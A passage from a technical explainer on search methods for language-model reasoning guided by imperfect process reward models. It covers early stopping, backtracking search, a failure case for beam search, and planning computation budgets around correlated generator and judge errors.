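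Random selection needs no extra computation, but completing every candidate needs a lot. In a ten-step search, the completions multiply the amount of text by about 5.5. The same value model also scores the completions, so a bias that affects finished solutions remains. Completing every candidate resembles lookahead search, which Snell and colleagues found performed poorly for the computation it used.

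Another option is to stop following the score partway through. Stopping near the peak in step quality saves computation, and it improved beam search on long traces. *Reasoning Is Not a Race* detects that peak using Z-scores of the PRM's recent scores. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. If recent step scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new score of 0.70 has a Z-score of −2, which suggests that quality has dropped.

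Z-scores need no labels, and they don't change if the PRM overrates every step by the same amount. But if the PRM overrates later steps more than earlier ones, its scores may stay level while real quality falls, and the search will miss the peak.

### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, propose a search that can undo its choices. It moves through the tree of partial solutions one step at a time, choosing each move at random in proportion to its weight. From a partial solution $x$, going back a step has weight $\hat V(x)$, the value model's score, and going forward to a longer partial solution $y$ has weight $\pi(y\mid x)\hat V(y)$, where $\pi$ is the generator's probability. For technical reasons, the search stays where it is half of the time.

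When the search can backtrack, it moves to an overrated partial solution more often, but the same score also makes it more likely to leave. Suppose a problem has two equally probable first steps, each of which leads to a correct answer 40% of the time after one more step. The value model scores one correctly, at 0.4, and the other at 0.8. An exact check gives wrong final answers a score of zero. Without backtracking, 67% of the answers come from the overrated step. With backtracking, the share is 50% in the long run, as if the value model had made no error. The paper's experiments save time by stopping at the first complete solution, which would make the share 57% in this example.

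The main theorem assumes that final answers can be checked exactly and that every other score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. For solutions of $H$ steps, the search then needs on the order of $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithms, to produce correct solutions in almost exactly the same proportions as the generator. Some runs end on a partial solution and have to start again, which brings the total to about $H^3$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 moves for ten steps and a million for a hundred. Without backtracking, small errors can accumulate until the search's output looks little like the target distribution.

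An exact check already ensures that any solution the search returns is correct. The benefit of the search is that it may find one much faster than sampling complete solutions would, without favouring particular kinds of solution. Most problems that need a learned score have no such check. For these, a second theorem requires the errors to be small only on average, but its guarantee is much weaker. The search may neglect a share $\delta$ of the target distribution, and every other solution appears at least $\delta/(48H(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ times as often as it should. With ten steps, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this minimum is 1/19,200. The search can still reach correct solutions, but another method is needed to identify them.

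The paper also shows that beam search can fail even when every score is exact. In its example, a solution is a string of 20 binary digits, all equally likely. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Starting with 0 has an average reward of $2^{-10}$, half as much as starting with 1. A beam of up to 512 partial solutions eventually drops every string that starts with 0, so the search gets a reward of about 0.002. A search that samples strings in proportion to their reward gets a reward of 1 a third of the time.

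This failure depends on partial credit. If an answer is either right or wrong, and the search considers every possible next step, exact scores can't cause this failure. A partial solution with some chance of success always has a continuation with at least the same chance, so the search can follow the scores to a correct answer. For mathematics, errors in the scores are the greater concern.

Rohatgi's team tested backtracking on small language tasks rather than mathematics. When the generator completed sequences of brackets, no setting of the simpler searches they compared had both higher accuracy and more variety than backtracking. When it wrote Python test cases, backtracking brought the lengths of the results closer to the target distribution, while the other two measures stayed about the same. They note that these benefits mostly come with extra computation.

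### Measuring the classifier's errors first

All of these methods have a setting for how closely to follow the score, and the best value depends on how often the score is wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates this from a pilot on a set of problems, usually with 8 to 64 labelled samples each. The pilot measures how often each generator is right, how often the classifier accepts right and wrong answers, and how far the mistakes coincide. A planner then predicts the accuracy of each way of allocating the budget, including which generators to use, how many samples to draw and how many times to check each sample.

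Extra computation helps less when attempts fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once, but they actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second generator doesn't necessarily help. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems, so they mostly fail on the same ones.

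Classifiers share mistakes too. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Asking more judges and taking the majority can then make things worse. If a majority of $k$ judgements accepts correct answers at a rate $T_k$ and wrong ones at a rate $F_k$, it lowers the maximum accuracy on a problem when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

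Suppose a judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the rest. It accepts a third of the wrong answers 80% of the time, and always rejects the others. If we take the majority of three judgements, the acceptance rate for correct answers stays at 90%, but the rate for wrong ones rises from 27% to 30%. If half of the answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 77% to 75%. Real judges met the condition on MATH-500 but not on the science benchmark GPQA.

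In tests on mathematics, science, programming and software agents, the planner's choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one of these areas. The planner can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order.

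The pilot is useful only if its problems resemble the later ones. It is also less informative about best-of-n with a learned score, because accuracy in large pools depends on the few highest scores, and a small pilot contains few of those. The paper's formula forecast accuracy well beyond the pilot better than simple curve fitting did when the classifier only accepts or rejects answers, but not when the search returns the highest-scoring answer.
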